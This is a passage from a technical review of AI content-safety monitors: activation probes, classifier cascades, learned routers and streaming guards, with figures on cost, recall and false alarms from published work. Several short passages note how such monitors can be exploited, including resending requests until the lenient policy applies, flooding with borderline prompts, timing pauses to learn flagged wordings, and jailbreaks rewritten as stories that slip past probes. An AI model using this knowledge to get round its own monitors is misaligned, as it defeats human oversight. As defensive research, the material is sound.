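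Meyoyan and Del Corro found similar results on public test sets. On WildGuardMix, their 35-million-parameter probe had an F1 of 88.6, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, a separate guard model with 7 billion parameters. When they trained the probe on WildGuardMix and tested it on ToxicChat, it scored 72.9 and WildGuard scored 70.8. Simple pooling over the same activations scored 82.8 and 53.3 on these two tests, so the method of combining tokens and layers again made a large difference.

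They repeated the ToxicChat test with two larger guarded models, this time training on ToxicChat itself. F1 was 84.5 for Llama-3.2-3B, 86.2 for a model with 20 billion parameters and 83.8 for one with 30 billion. The two larger models are mixtures of experts that use only 3 to 4 billion parameters for each token, about as many as Llama, so the comparison doesn't show how much a probe gains from a model that does far more computation per token.

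### Access, retraining and timing

A probe needs the guarded model's activations. A company that uses another developer's model through an API usually receives only text, so it has to rely on the provider's probe or run a separate guard model. Premise 2 still largely applies to such a company.

A probe works with only one model, so a developer that releases a new version has to collect activations again, retrain the probe and reset the threshold. Training can require little computing power. Google DeepMind's team saves the activations to disk and trains its probes on much less hardware than the full Gemini model needs.

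Saving activations takes more storage when a probe reads every layer. With the Gemma example's figures and 2 bytes per number, one layer takes about 8 kilobytes per token and all 46 layers take about 377 kilobytes. For 70,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, the total is about 0.6 terabytes for one layer and 26 terabytes for all of them. This is probably why Anthropic recomputes the activations during training instead of storing them. Testing may be a greater burden than storage, since red-teamers would ideally attack each new combination of model and probe. A separate guard model can be kept when the guarded model changes, but its developer should still check that it works on the new model's answers.

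A probe can't act until the guarded model has started processing the prompt, and it can't classify the whole prompt until prefill is nearly finished. Unlike a filter that runs beforehand, it saves little or none of the computation spent on a prompt that it then blocks. This matters little to the user, because the verdict is available at about the same time as the first token. As Meyoyan and Del Corro point out, the server can still stop the answer before sending any text. For an agent, the check also comes before any tool call that the prompt could trigger.

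## Cascades that send only doubtful cases to a larger classifier

A probe adds almost no compute, but it misses some attacks that a language model would catch. A developer can combine the two in a cascade, where the probe checks everything and passes doubtful cases to the language model. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to 2001 work on finding objects in images, where a fast test rejected most of the negative examples and left the ambiguous ones for slower tests.

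### What a cascade costs

Let *C*<sub>1</sub> be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange and *C*<sub>2</sub> the cost of running the second. If the first stage escalates a share *f* of all traffic, the average cost per exchange is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

The share *f* is the escalation rate. It is very close to the first stage's false positive rate, because harmful requests are so rare that almost everything the first stage escalates is harmless.

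Anthropic built one cascade before it added probes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the second stage was a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the first stage used about a third as much compute, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If *C*<sub>2</sub> is 1, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the paper reports.

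When the first stage uses most of the compute, escalating less saves little. Halving the escalation rate to 5% would cut this cascade's total compute by about 12%, while halving the first stage's compute would cut the total by 38%. Using an activation probe as the first stage brings *C*<sub>1</sub> close to zero, leaving a total of about *f* × *C*<sub>2</sub>. Anthropic's later system does this and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055, about one eighth of 0.43. The paper also reports a roughly eightfold reduction.

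This weakens premise 2, that a monitor must be far smaller than the guarded model, because only the first stage has to use little computation. If a probe sent only 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier as large as the guarded model, that classifier would add about 5.5% to the computation.

Anthropic's savings came from newer models and more efficient software as well as from cascading. By the formula, the cascade without a probe should cost 2.3 times less than running its second stage on all traffic. In practice, it cost 5.4 times less than the previous system, a single classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the updated second stage alone, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the formula predicts. The update therefore probably saved more than the cascade did.

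### Harmful requests that the first stage misses

In the simplest cascade, the second stage can only confirm or clear what the first stage escalates. The cascade's recall is then

$$r = r_1 \times r_2$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the share of harmful requests that the first stage escalates and *r*<sub>2</sub> is the share of those that the second stage catches. With recalls of 0.98 and 0.95, the result is 0.93. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the first stage escalates 980 and the second catches 931 of them. A perfect second stage would catch all 980, but it could do nothing about the other 20 because it would never receive them.

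A cascade loses recall, compared with running the second stage on every request, when the first stage misses harmful requests that the second stage would have caught. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of all harmful requests and the second stage, run on everything, would miss 5%. If the second stage would also have missed all of that 2%, the cascade still catches 95%. If it would have caught all of them, recall falls to 93%.

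In return, the developer gets a lower false positive rate, because the system blocks a harmless request only if both stages flag it. The strong and weak classifiers from the earlier bell-curve example show how much this can help. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the weak classifier caught 39% of harmful requests. As a first stage, it can flag 10% of harmless requests, and at that threshold it catches 96% of harmful ones.

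Suppose the strong classifier is the second stage and the two classifiers make independent errors. Only 10% of harmless requests reach the second stage, so it can wrongly flag 0.5% of those and keep the overall false positive rate at 0.05%. At this looser threshold it catches 97.7% of the harmful requests it receives, so the cascade catches 93.5% of all harmful requests, compared with 90% for the strong classifier alone at the same false positive rate.

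This calculation optimistically assumes that the two classifiers' errors are independent. A harmless question about nerve agents will probably get a high score from both, so the first stage will remove fewer of the second's false alarms than calculated. If it removes none, the second stage has to keep its original threshold, and the cascade can catch at most 90%.

Anthropic set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of the examples in its internal red-teaming data, because anything that stage passes gets no further check. It set the second stage's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when run alone. The cascade refuses only what the second stage flags, so it can't refuse more than 0.1% of those conversations.

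### Letting the first stage decide clear cases

A first stage can also block requests without asking the second. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, the probe's score *s* leads to one of three results:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

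Suppose that 60% of harmful requests score above the upper threshold and 38% score between the upper and lower thresholds. If the second stage catches 95% of the requests it receives, total recall is 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.95 = 0.96. A cascade that escalated all 98% would catch 93%. The lower threshold limits recall to 98% in both designs, because both pass everything below it.

The upper threshold saves very little computation in live traffic because so few requests score above it. It does let the system block the clearest cases immediately, and it prevents the second stage from overturning a correct block. However, it also leaves the first stage's most confident mistakes unchecked. Some of Google DeepMind's probes gave high scores to very long harmless prompts, and a cascade that used such a probe would refuse those prompts immediately.

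A simple way to choose the thresholds is to escalate everything within a fixed distance of the probe's usual cut-off. This applies the same margin above and below the cut-off, although false alarms and missed attacks are weighted differently. Kramár and colleagues instead start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe from the two ends of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per call avoided. Some moves lower the error because the probe classifies those prompts correctly and the language model does not.

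To hit an exact budget, a developer could pick between two such policies at random for each prompt. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could then resend a request until it got the more lenient policy. The policy with the lowest error doesn't need randomness.

### How the Gemini cascade compares with its parts

The first stage of this cascade is the probe that takes the highest of many short attention-weighted averages. The second is Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to detect cyberattack requests. They make quite different mistakes:

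| Test set | Error measured | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions, short | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |

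Neither the probe nor Flash is better at everything, so a system that used each for the prompts it handles well could beat both. The cascade tries to do this by using the probe's answer when the probe's score is extreme and Flash's answer otherwise. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, its weighted error was lower than both the probe's 2.64% and Flash's 2.04%. Sending a random 8% would give an expected error of about 2.59%, so nearly all the improvement came from choosing the right prompts to send.

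Sending more prompts to Flash past the best point raised the error, presumably because Flash was overruling the probe's correct verdicts. Cascades with Flash also beat cascades with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's largest model, at every cost level, even though the estimate understated Pro's cost by leaving out the text it generates while reasoning.

Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars of most of these cascades overlap. They also chose the best point using the test results, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. There is good evidence that the cascade roughly matches Flash at a small fraction of the cost, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate.

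The size of that fraction is also unclear. The paper puts it at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, but escalating 8% of prompts of average length would cost about one twelfth. Both figures can be right if the escalated prompts were much cheaper than average, which is possible because the test set includes prompts of around 900,000 tokens that dominate the cost. However, an appendix gives the escalation rate at the same point as about 3%, which would imply a cost closer to the stated one.

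### Averaging two scores

In the Gemini cascade, Flash's classification replaces the probe's. If both stages produce scores, the system can average them instead, which keeps information from both.

The bell-curve model shows when this helps. Take two classifiers that each separate harmful from harmless items by *d* standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Averaging doesn't change the distance between the centres of the two curves, but some of the errors cancel, so the curves become narrower. The separation becomes

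$$d_{\text{avg}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

For two classifiers like the weak one in the example, with *d* = 3, the recall at a false positive rate of 0.05% is:

| Correlation between errors | Separation after averaging | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (identical errors) | 3.00 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 3.08 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 57% |
| 0 (independent errors) | 4.24 | 83% |

Adding a second classifier can therefore help a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. This would explain why Anthropic's probe improved the Haiku classifier more than a second language model did. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the test data, which could exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and Haiku.

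Averaging can also reduce accuracy if one classifier is much weaker than the other. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.5, the average is less accurate than the stronger classifier alone if the weaker one has less than 73% of the stronger one's separation. A developer can avoid this by giving the weaker classifier less weight.

### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues presented Anthropic's system at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

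$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each *z* is a logit, a score before the system converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A higher value means the exchange looks more harmful.

Suppose the system blocks anything with a final logit above 0. (The real cut-off isn't public.) If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.75 and the system blocks the exchange, although the classifier alone would have let it through. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.15 and the user gets an answer. The second stage can therefore clear an exchange only if its logit is negative enough to outweigh the probe's.

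In an experiment on recorded jailbreaks, a cascade that averaged the two scores was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. By the compute formula, this requires an escalation rate of about 1%. The production system escalates about 5.5% of cases, so it uses about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run Haiku on everything.

The paper compares four systems:

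| System | Classifiers | Guarded model in tests | Compute, relative to the first system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | Haiku 3.5 and a smaller model | Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | A small model, then Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
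| Cascade with a probe | A probe, then the probe and Haiku 4.5 together | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The compute column shows each system's compute as a percentage of the first system's, not the overhead the monitor adds. Anthropic puts the overhead of its original classifiers at 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is consistent with the company's figure of roughly 1% for the new system. Similarly, the "50% increase in compute" that Anthropic mentions for the second system would raise an overhead of 23.7% to about 36%, rather than adding 50 percentage points.

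The multiplication is only a rough check. The 23.7% comes from an earlier version of the classifiers guarding an older model. The 1% is Anthropic's estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4, but the system guards Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet models generally cost less to run than Opus models, so the same monitor would probably be a larger share of the total for Sonnet.

The final system refuses more traffic than the cascade without a probe, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean 5,000 refusals instead of 3,600. The probe is a plausible cause, because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and in this system it also affects the final verdict. But the rates come from different periods and probably from users of different models, so differences in traffic may explain some of the increase. Despite refusing more traffic,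 the final system used an eighth as much compute and did better in red-teaming.

Anthropic's post describes the new system's refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's. That compares 0.05% with 0.38%, and the 0.38% counts only extra refusals. The closest comparison is with the first system in the table, Anthropic's more recent version of the original design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new rate is about 32% lower than that.

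### Routing by the probe's uncertainty

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested cascades on detecting conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, a broader task than finding harmful requests. A question about a medical emergency is high-stakes, for example, even though the request is harmless.

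Their probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The second stage is one of several Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which the researchers either prompted or trained for the task. The system ranks conversations by probe score and sends the second stage the share closest to the median. It then averages the two scores for those conversations and keeps the probe's score for the rest. The researchers also tried escalating the conversations with the highest or lowest scores, and using the second stage's score or the higher of the two instead of the average. Escalating the conversations closest to the median and averaging the scores worked most consistently.

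Combining the probe with a second-stage model gave a higher AUROC than either alone, except when the second stage was a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which used the most compute. Even a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that was less accurate than the probe improved the result. A cascade that sent 40% of conversations to a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama was as accurate as running that Llama on all of them. More generally, cascades could match a good second-stage model with a half to a third of the compute.

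The averaging formula can explain the exception. The prompted 70-billion-parameter model performed much better than the probe, so weighting their scores equally could dilute the better one. The probe also read that model's activations, which may have made their errors more alike. The cascade still came close to the larger model's accuracy with a fraction of the compute.

The method of choosing which conversations to escalate would need to change for rare harms. Half the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median score was close to the boundary between the two groups. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, the median request would be obviously harmless, and escalating requests with scores near the median would waste the second stage. A developer would have to escalate requests with scores near the blocking threshold, which would be close to the top of the score range in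 such traffic.

At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probe nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They report the cascades' accuracy as AUROC, so it isn't clear how much the second stage helps at a false positive rate that low.

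### Training a router to recognise hard cases

A first stage's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which requests it should escalate. It may have low confidence on a request that the second stage would also get wrong, so escalating it wastes computation. It may also misclassify, with high confidence, a request that the second stage would get right. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) therefore uses a separately trained classifier, called a router, to predict when a larger guard model would correct a smaller one's error.

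On the WildGuardMix test set, the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.67, and the 8-billion-parameter version had 0.71. If a perfect router used the larger model only where it was right and the smaller one was wrong, F1 would be 0.81, and the larger model would process only 5.09% of the items. The perfect router scores well above the larger model alone because the smaller model is right about many items that the larger one gets wrong. No real router can reach this score, since it would have to know the correct labels in advance.

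To train the real router, the researchers ran both guard models on labelled examples. They labelled an example 1 if only the larger model was right and 0 otherwise. Few examples were labelled 1, so they had another language model write seven paraphrases of each example, and they balanced the two labels during training. The router is a three-layer neural network that reads the smaller guard's hidden state at the last token. This makes it a kind of activation probe on the guard model rather than the model it guards, and it adds little computation.

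They compared the router with a rule that escalated whenever the smaller guard was uncertain, meaning that its probability of "unsafe" was between about 11% and 89%. Averaged over six test sets, the router had an F1 of 0.50 at identifying the cases that needed the larger model, and the uncertainty rule had 0.35. Three standard methods of correcting the smaller guard's probabilities made the rule worse. The rule did better than the router on one test set, OpenAI's moderation data, where it had an F1 of 0.42 and the router had 0.35. The rule used a fixed cut-off, and a developer might get better results by tuning it.

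The router brought the combined system's accuracy close to the larger guard's, with less added latency than any other method. When the researchers replaced the larger guard with IBM's Granite Guardian, the router again identified hard cases better on average. On two test sets, some uncertainty rules improved accuracy slightly more than the router did, but they were slower because they escalated more often.

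Lee and colleagues also derive a limit on how much routing mistakes can cost:

$$R_{\text{router}} \le R_{\text{perfect}} + M\sqrt{P(\text{wrong routing})}$$

*R* is the average loss, which measures how far the guard's probabilities are from the correct labels, and *M* measures how much the two guards' losses typically differ. A routing mistake matters only if the guards disagree, so the limit is tight when *M* is small. The second term is proportional to the square root of the chance of a routing mistake, so cutting that chance from 4% to 1% only halves the term, from 0.2*M* to 0.1*M*.

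The bound doesn't show how well a router will do on unfamiliar requests. On HarmBench, the router escalated persuasion attacks most often, as a perfect router would have. It escalated less often for a well-known attack that adds machine-generated text to a prompt, probably because the smaller guard's training data included many examples. For a new kind of attack, the router might fail to detect the smaller guard's errors. *SafeRoute* reports a related weakness, that the router has no direct information about what the larger guard has learned. Giving the router the larger guard's hidden states made it more accurate, but the whole system was then slower than running the larger guard on every request.

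### The delay for escalated users

The average delay in a cascade follows the same formula as the average cost, but it doesn't show how long the slow cases take. Suppose a probe takes 5 milliseconds, the second stage takes 200, and the escalation rate is 5.5%. (The times are invented.) The average delay is 16 milliseconds, but 94.5% of users wait 5 milliseconds and the rest wait 205. The median and the 90th percentile are both 5 milliseconds, and the slow cases appear only from the 95th percentile up. A developer who sets a target for the 90th percentile, as Uber did, wouldn't notice them.

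Almost all the users who wait are harmless. At 10 million exchanges a day, a 5.5% escalation rate means 550,000 escalations, of which at most 100 are for harmful requests in the earlier example. A person with 20 exchanges a day would average about one escalation a day, and a chemist would probably have far more. If escalations occur independently, an agent that makes 40 separately checked tool calls in a task has about a 90% chance of at least one.

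For a chat user, an extra fifth of a second matters less than a wrong refusal. The delay can be longer in a long conversation, because the second stage has to process all of it without stored results to reuse. Unlike a single parallel monitor, the second stage also can't start at the same time as the guarded model, because it runs only after the first stage finds a case doubtful. While the second stage runs, the guarded model can keep generating text that the server holds back. The user still waits for the second verdict, but part of the answer is ready by then.

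The second stage also needs spare capacity. If a developer buys only enough hardware for 5.5% of traffic and the escalation rate doubles, perhaps because a chemical accident is in the news, requests will queue. The developer then has to make people wait, let some exchanges through based on the probe alone, or refuse them. An attacker could cause the same problem by sending large numbers of borderline requests. Attackers could also use a noticeable pause to work out which wordings the first stage flags.

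Published results show little about how serious these delays are. Cunningham and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues report how much computation their cascades save, but not how long users wait when their requests are escalated. Lee and colleagues measure latency, but as an average relative to the smaller guard, which hides the slowest cases.

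## Judging an answer while it is still being written

The probe in Anthropic's production cascade is a streaming classifier, meaning it scores an answer as the model writes it. Waiting for more text before stopping an answer can make the decision more reliable, but the user may see more harmful text in the meantime.

### Delay and exposed text

A server can limit how much unsafe text the user sees by holding new text in a buffer until the classifier has checked it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs this check at the end of each sentence, as a middle ground between checking every token and checking only the whole answer. The model writes the next sentence while the classifier checks the previous one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. After the first sentence, this adds no delay as long as the classifier checks a sentence faster than the model writes one.

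The table compares the options using an invented example, in which a model writes a 400-token answer at 50 tokens a second and the harmful part begins at token 201. Each check takes 60 milliseconds, and checks can overlap. The last two columns show how many harmful tokens a user sees if the classifier must read 10 or 60 of them to recognise the harm.

| Method | Wait for first text | Shown, if it needs 10 | Shown, if it needs 60 |
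|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold back the whole answer | 8.06 s | 0 | 0 |
| Release checked blocks of 40 tokens | 0.86 s | 0 | 40 |
| Check every token before releasing it | 0.08 s | 9 | 59 |
| Show every token at once, check it afterwards | 0.02 s | 13 | 63 |

Releasing an answer in blocks exposes the user to less harmful text than releasing it token by token, even though the classifier runs less often, because the user always sees text at least a block behind what the model has generated. But 40-token blocks can't fully protect the user from harm that takes 60 tokens to recognise. Only holding back the whole answer can, and the server then generates all 400 tokens of a harmful answer before discarding it.

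When a guard flags an unfinished answer, the system can go back and have the model try again. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, tested a system called CARE that does this up to five times, holding back 40 tokens as the model writes. An automated judge rated 47.5% of the answers safe without the system and 85.7% with it. On average, users would have waited for 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Ordinary users would probably wait much less, because about nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful.

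### How false alarms add up

A streaming classifier has many chances to stop a harmless answer. If each check has a false alarm chance of *q* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n \approx nq$$

If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, an answer checked 50 times has about a 0.05% chance of one, which is the same as the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system. Checking every token of a 1,000-token answer would raise the chance to about 1%.

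The checks are not independent, because each one reads nearly the same text as the one before. A harmless answer about nerve agents might set off the classifier at dozens of positions, so the same number of false alarms falls on fewer answers. If all 50 checks always agreed, the false-alarm rate per answer would be 0.001%. The approximation *nq* is an upper limit however the checks are related, so 0.05% is close to the worst case.

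This limit holds only if *q* is the error rate on unfinished text, which can be much higher than the rate on finished answers. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) trained four classifiers on whole answers, then ran them after every token. Macro F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Classifier | Macro F1, whole answer | Macro F1, every token | False positives, whole answer | False positives, every token |
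|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

Most of the accuracy loss came from false alarms, and three of the four classifiers caught slightly more harmful answers than before. The largest model lost the most accuracy.

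Yu and colleagues found a similar problem with published guard models. The figures below are averages over their five test sets:

| Guard | Trained to judge | Unsafe answers caught within two sentences | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Whole answers | 78% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | Whole answers | 80% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | Every token | 70% | 9.3% |
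| SentGuard, 4 billion | Answers cut at a sentence end | 90.5% | 7.4% |

On StreamSafe, a test set that includes written reasoning, the ordinary Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 95.3 on finished answers but flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point while they were being written, a problem that testing only on finished answers would miss.

SentGuard did best overall, though Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe themselves and trained SentGuard on it. Their results only partly support their claim that token-level guards raise frequent false alarms. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a token-level guard, flagged fewer safe answers than SentGuard on two of the five test sets, and its bigger weakness was reacting late. SentGuard's 7.4% false-alarm rate is about 150 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system, although sensitive answers are far rarer in ordinary traffic than in these test sets.

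### Requiring more than one flag

Li and colleagues reduce false alarms by stopping an answer only after *k* tokens have been flagged in total. In their streaming monitor, raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small *k* for a children's service, where a miss is worse, and a larger one for customer support.

Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flagged tokens in a row before it treats an answer as unsafe. This helps avoid false alarms in long answers, where a running total of flags would never reset. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of tokens, independently of each other, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would collect at least 10 flags more often than not, but would have only about a 10% chance of two in a row. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so the two-in-a-row rule is less effective than this.

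*PGuard* instead reduces the number of checks. It can compute a score only once every few tokens while updating its running summary at every token, so each score still reflects the tokens it skipped.

### When two answers share an opening

Training a streaming classifier is awkward because most labels apply to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph on why poaching is illegal. One ends there, and the other goes on to give instructions for poaching. Every token in the shared opening has the label "harmless" in one copy and "harmful" in the other. If the classifier gives the opening a score of *s*, its average loss under ordinary training is

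$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln s-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-s)$$

which is lowest at *s* = ½. As a forecast, one half is correct, since half of the answers with this opening do turn harmful. But the monitor needs to know whether the text so far is harmful, and a paragraph against poaching isn't.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to how they train their probe. They average the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

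$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the probe's logit at token *t*. If one harmless token gets a logit of 10 and the 15 around it get −3, the average is −2.2, so the one high logit doesn't push it above zero. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the logits jump from −3 to 3 when the harm starts, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. In practice, the moving average described earlier replaces the window because it needs only one stored number instead of 16.

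The other change is to the loss, which gives more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=16}^{T}w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=16}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

*T* is the number of tokens, *y* is the label of the whole exchange, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln σ(*z̄<sub>t</sub>*) for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − σ(*z̄<sub>t</sub>*)) for a harmless one. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. A very high value would make them equal, and a value near zero would put all the weight on the most suspicious position. Anthropic used τ = 1.

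Take four positions with averaged logits of −3, −2, 0 and 3:

| Position | Averaged logit | Score | Weight | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.944 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Ordinary average | | | | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| Weighted loss | | | | 0.10 | 2.91 |

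If the exchange is harmful, these are the scores a developer would want, because they are low during the opening and high once the harm appears. Ordinary training would still give a loss of 1.48, nearly 90% of it from the first two positions, and would push the scores at those positions up. The weighted loss is only 0.10, so the probe can keep its scores for the opening low.

If the exchange is harmless, the score at position 4 is a serious mistake, because in deployment it would have cut off the answer. Ordinary training averages this error with the smaller errors at the other three positions, which gives a loss of 0.98. The weighted loss is about three times as high.

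The method depends on the probe finding some sign of harm. If the probe gave all four positions of a harmful exchange a logit of −3, the weights would be equal and training would raise the score at every position, including the opening.

In Anthropic's ablation, which removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, the probe without either change let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. The weighted loss also beat an alternative from Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which trains on the highest score so far. Training on the highest score matches how a streaming classifier stops an answer, but each training example then adjusts only the highest-scoring position.

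However, these tests counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even near the end of the answer. They show that the changes help the probe recognise harmful exchanges, but they don't measure how much harmful text a user would see before the flag.

### Labelling where the harm begins

Other developers try to find the point where an answer turns harmful and train their classifiers on it. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team cut each harmful answer after each token and had several language models continue it. If the full-text Qwen3Guard classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, the cut became a candidate for the turning point. Because some prompts lead to harmful continuations after almost any opening, the team also required a model with 235 billion parameters to classify the text up to the cut as unsafe on its own. The team labeled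 the first token that passed both tests, and every token after it, as harmful.

Li and colleagues used a much cruder method. A language model marked the harmful sentences in each answer, and they then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. To compensate for such rough labels, they trained their monitor to judge the whole answer as well, and penalised contradictions between the two judgements:

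$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}=-\ln(1-c+c\,m)$$

Here *c* is the score for the whole answer and *m* is the highest score of any token. When *c* is 0.9, the penalty is 1.66 if *m* is 0.1 and 0.09 if *m* is 0.9. Removing this penalty lowered macro F1 by 0.9 to 5.4 points, depending on model size.

With this training, macro F1 was between 95.6 and 97.9. That is within 0.3 points of the whole-answer classifier at the two smaller sizes and 4.7 points higher at 7 billion parameters, so most of the loss in the earlier table was avoidable. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful answer after 18% of its text. For an answer of average length, that is about 75 words, which can be enough to include the first step of a harmful recipe.

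These results come from test answers collected and labelled in the same way as the training data. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on three other sets of answers, where its mean F1 on harmful answers was 74.5. The full-text Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters scored 77.7.

### The accuracy lost by Qwen3Guard-Stream

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate guard model with two small classifiers on its last layer. One judges the prompt when it is complete, and the other judges every token of the answer. It comes in the same sizes as the full-text Qwen3Guard, which makes it possible to estimate the cost of judging early. These are mean F1 scores on English test sets:

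| Size | Prompts, full-text version | Prompts, streaming version | Answers, full-text version | Answers, streaming version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 88.1 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 billion | 89.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8 billion | 90.0 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 81.1 |

The streaming version lost 1.9 to 2.8 points on answers. It also lost 0.2 to 1.8 points on prompts, which it reads in full before judging. Some of the loss on answers therefore probably comes from the different design or training, and judging unfinished text may account for only one or two points, a small loss compared with the 14 points that Li and colleagues' largest whole-answer classifier lost.

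To test the guard's timing, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the guard detected their unsafe content within 128 tokens only about 67% of the time. Both tests left out answers on which the annotators disagreed, so they probably exclude many answers that turn unsafe gradually or ambiguously.

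Fang and colleagues report that in 300 answers with easily located harm, Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop the answer before the first harmful token. Stopping early is useful when an answer does turn harmful, but if the guard is reacting to keywords, as they suspect, it will also stop harmless answers that contain the same words. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes this kind of over-refusal to streaming guards not seeing the rest of the answer, which it says also makes them weaker against jailbreaks.

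Their own guard, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of the full-text Qwen3Guard into many separate features, picks out about 32 that are more active on unsafe text, and tracks their weighted sum at each token. Its mean F1 on answers was 84.3, compared with 77.7 for the full-text Qwen3Guard. But the lead comes entirely from one of the three test sets, Safe-RLHF, where it scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard scored 63.2. On the other two, it scored 2 to 4 points lower than Qwen3Guard. Yu and colleagues report an F1 of 93.2 for Qwen3Guard on their version of Safe-RLHF, so the gap may be due more to how each team prepared the test than to the guards.

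### Reading the answer together with the prompt

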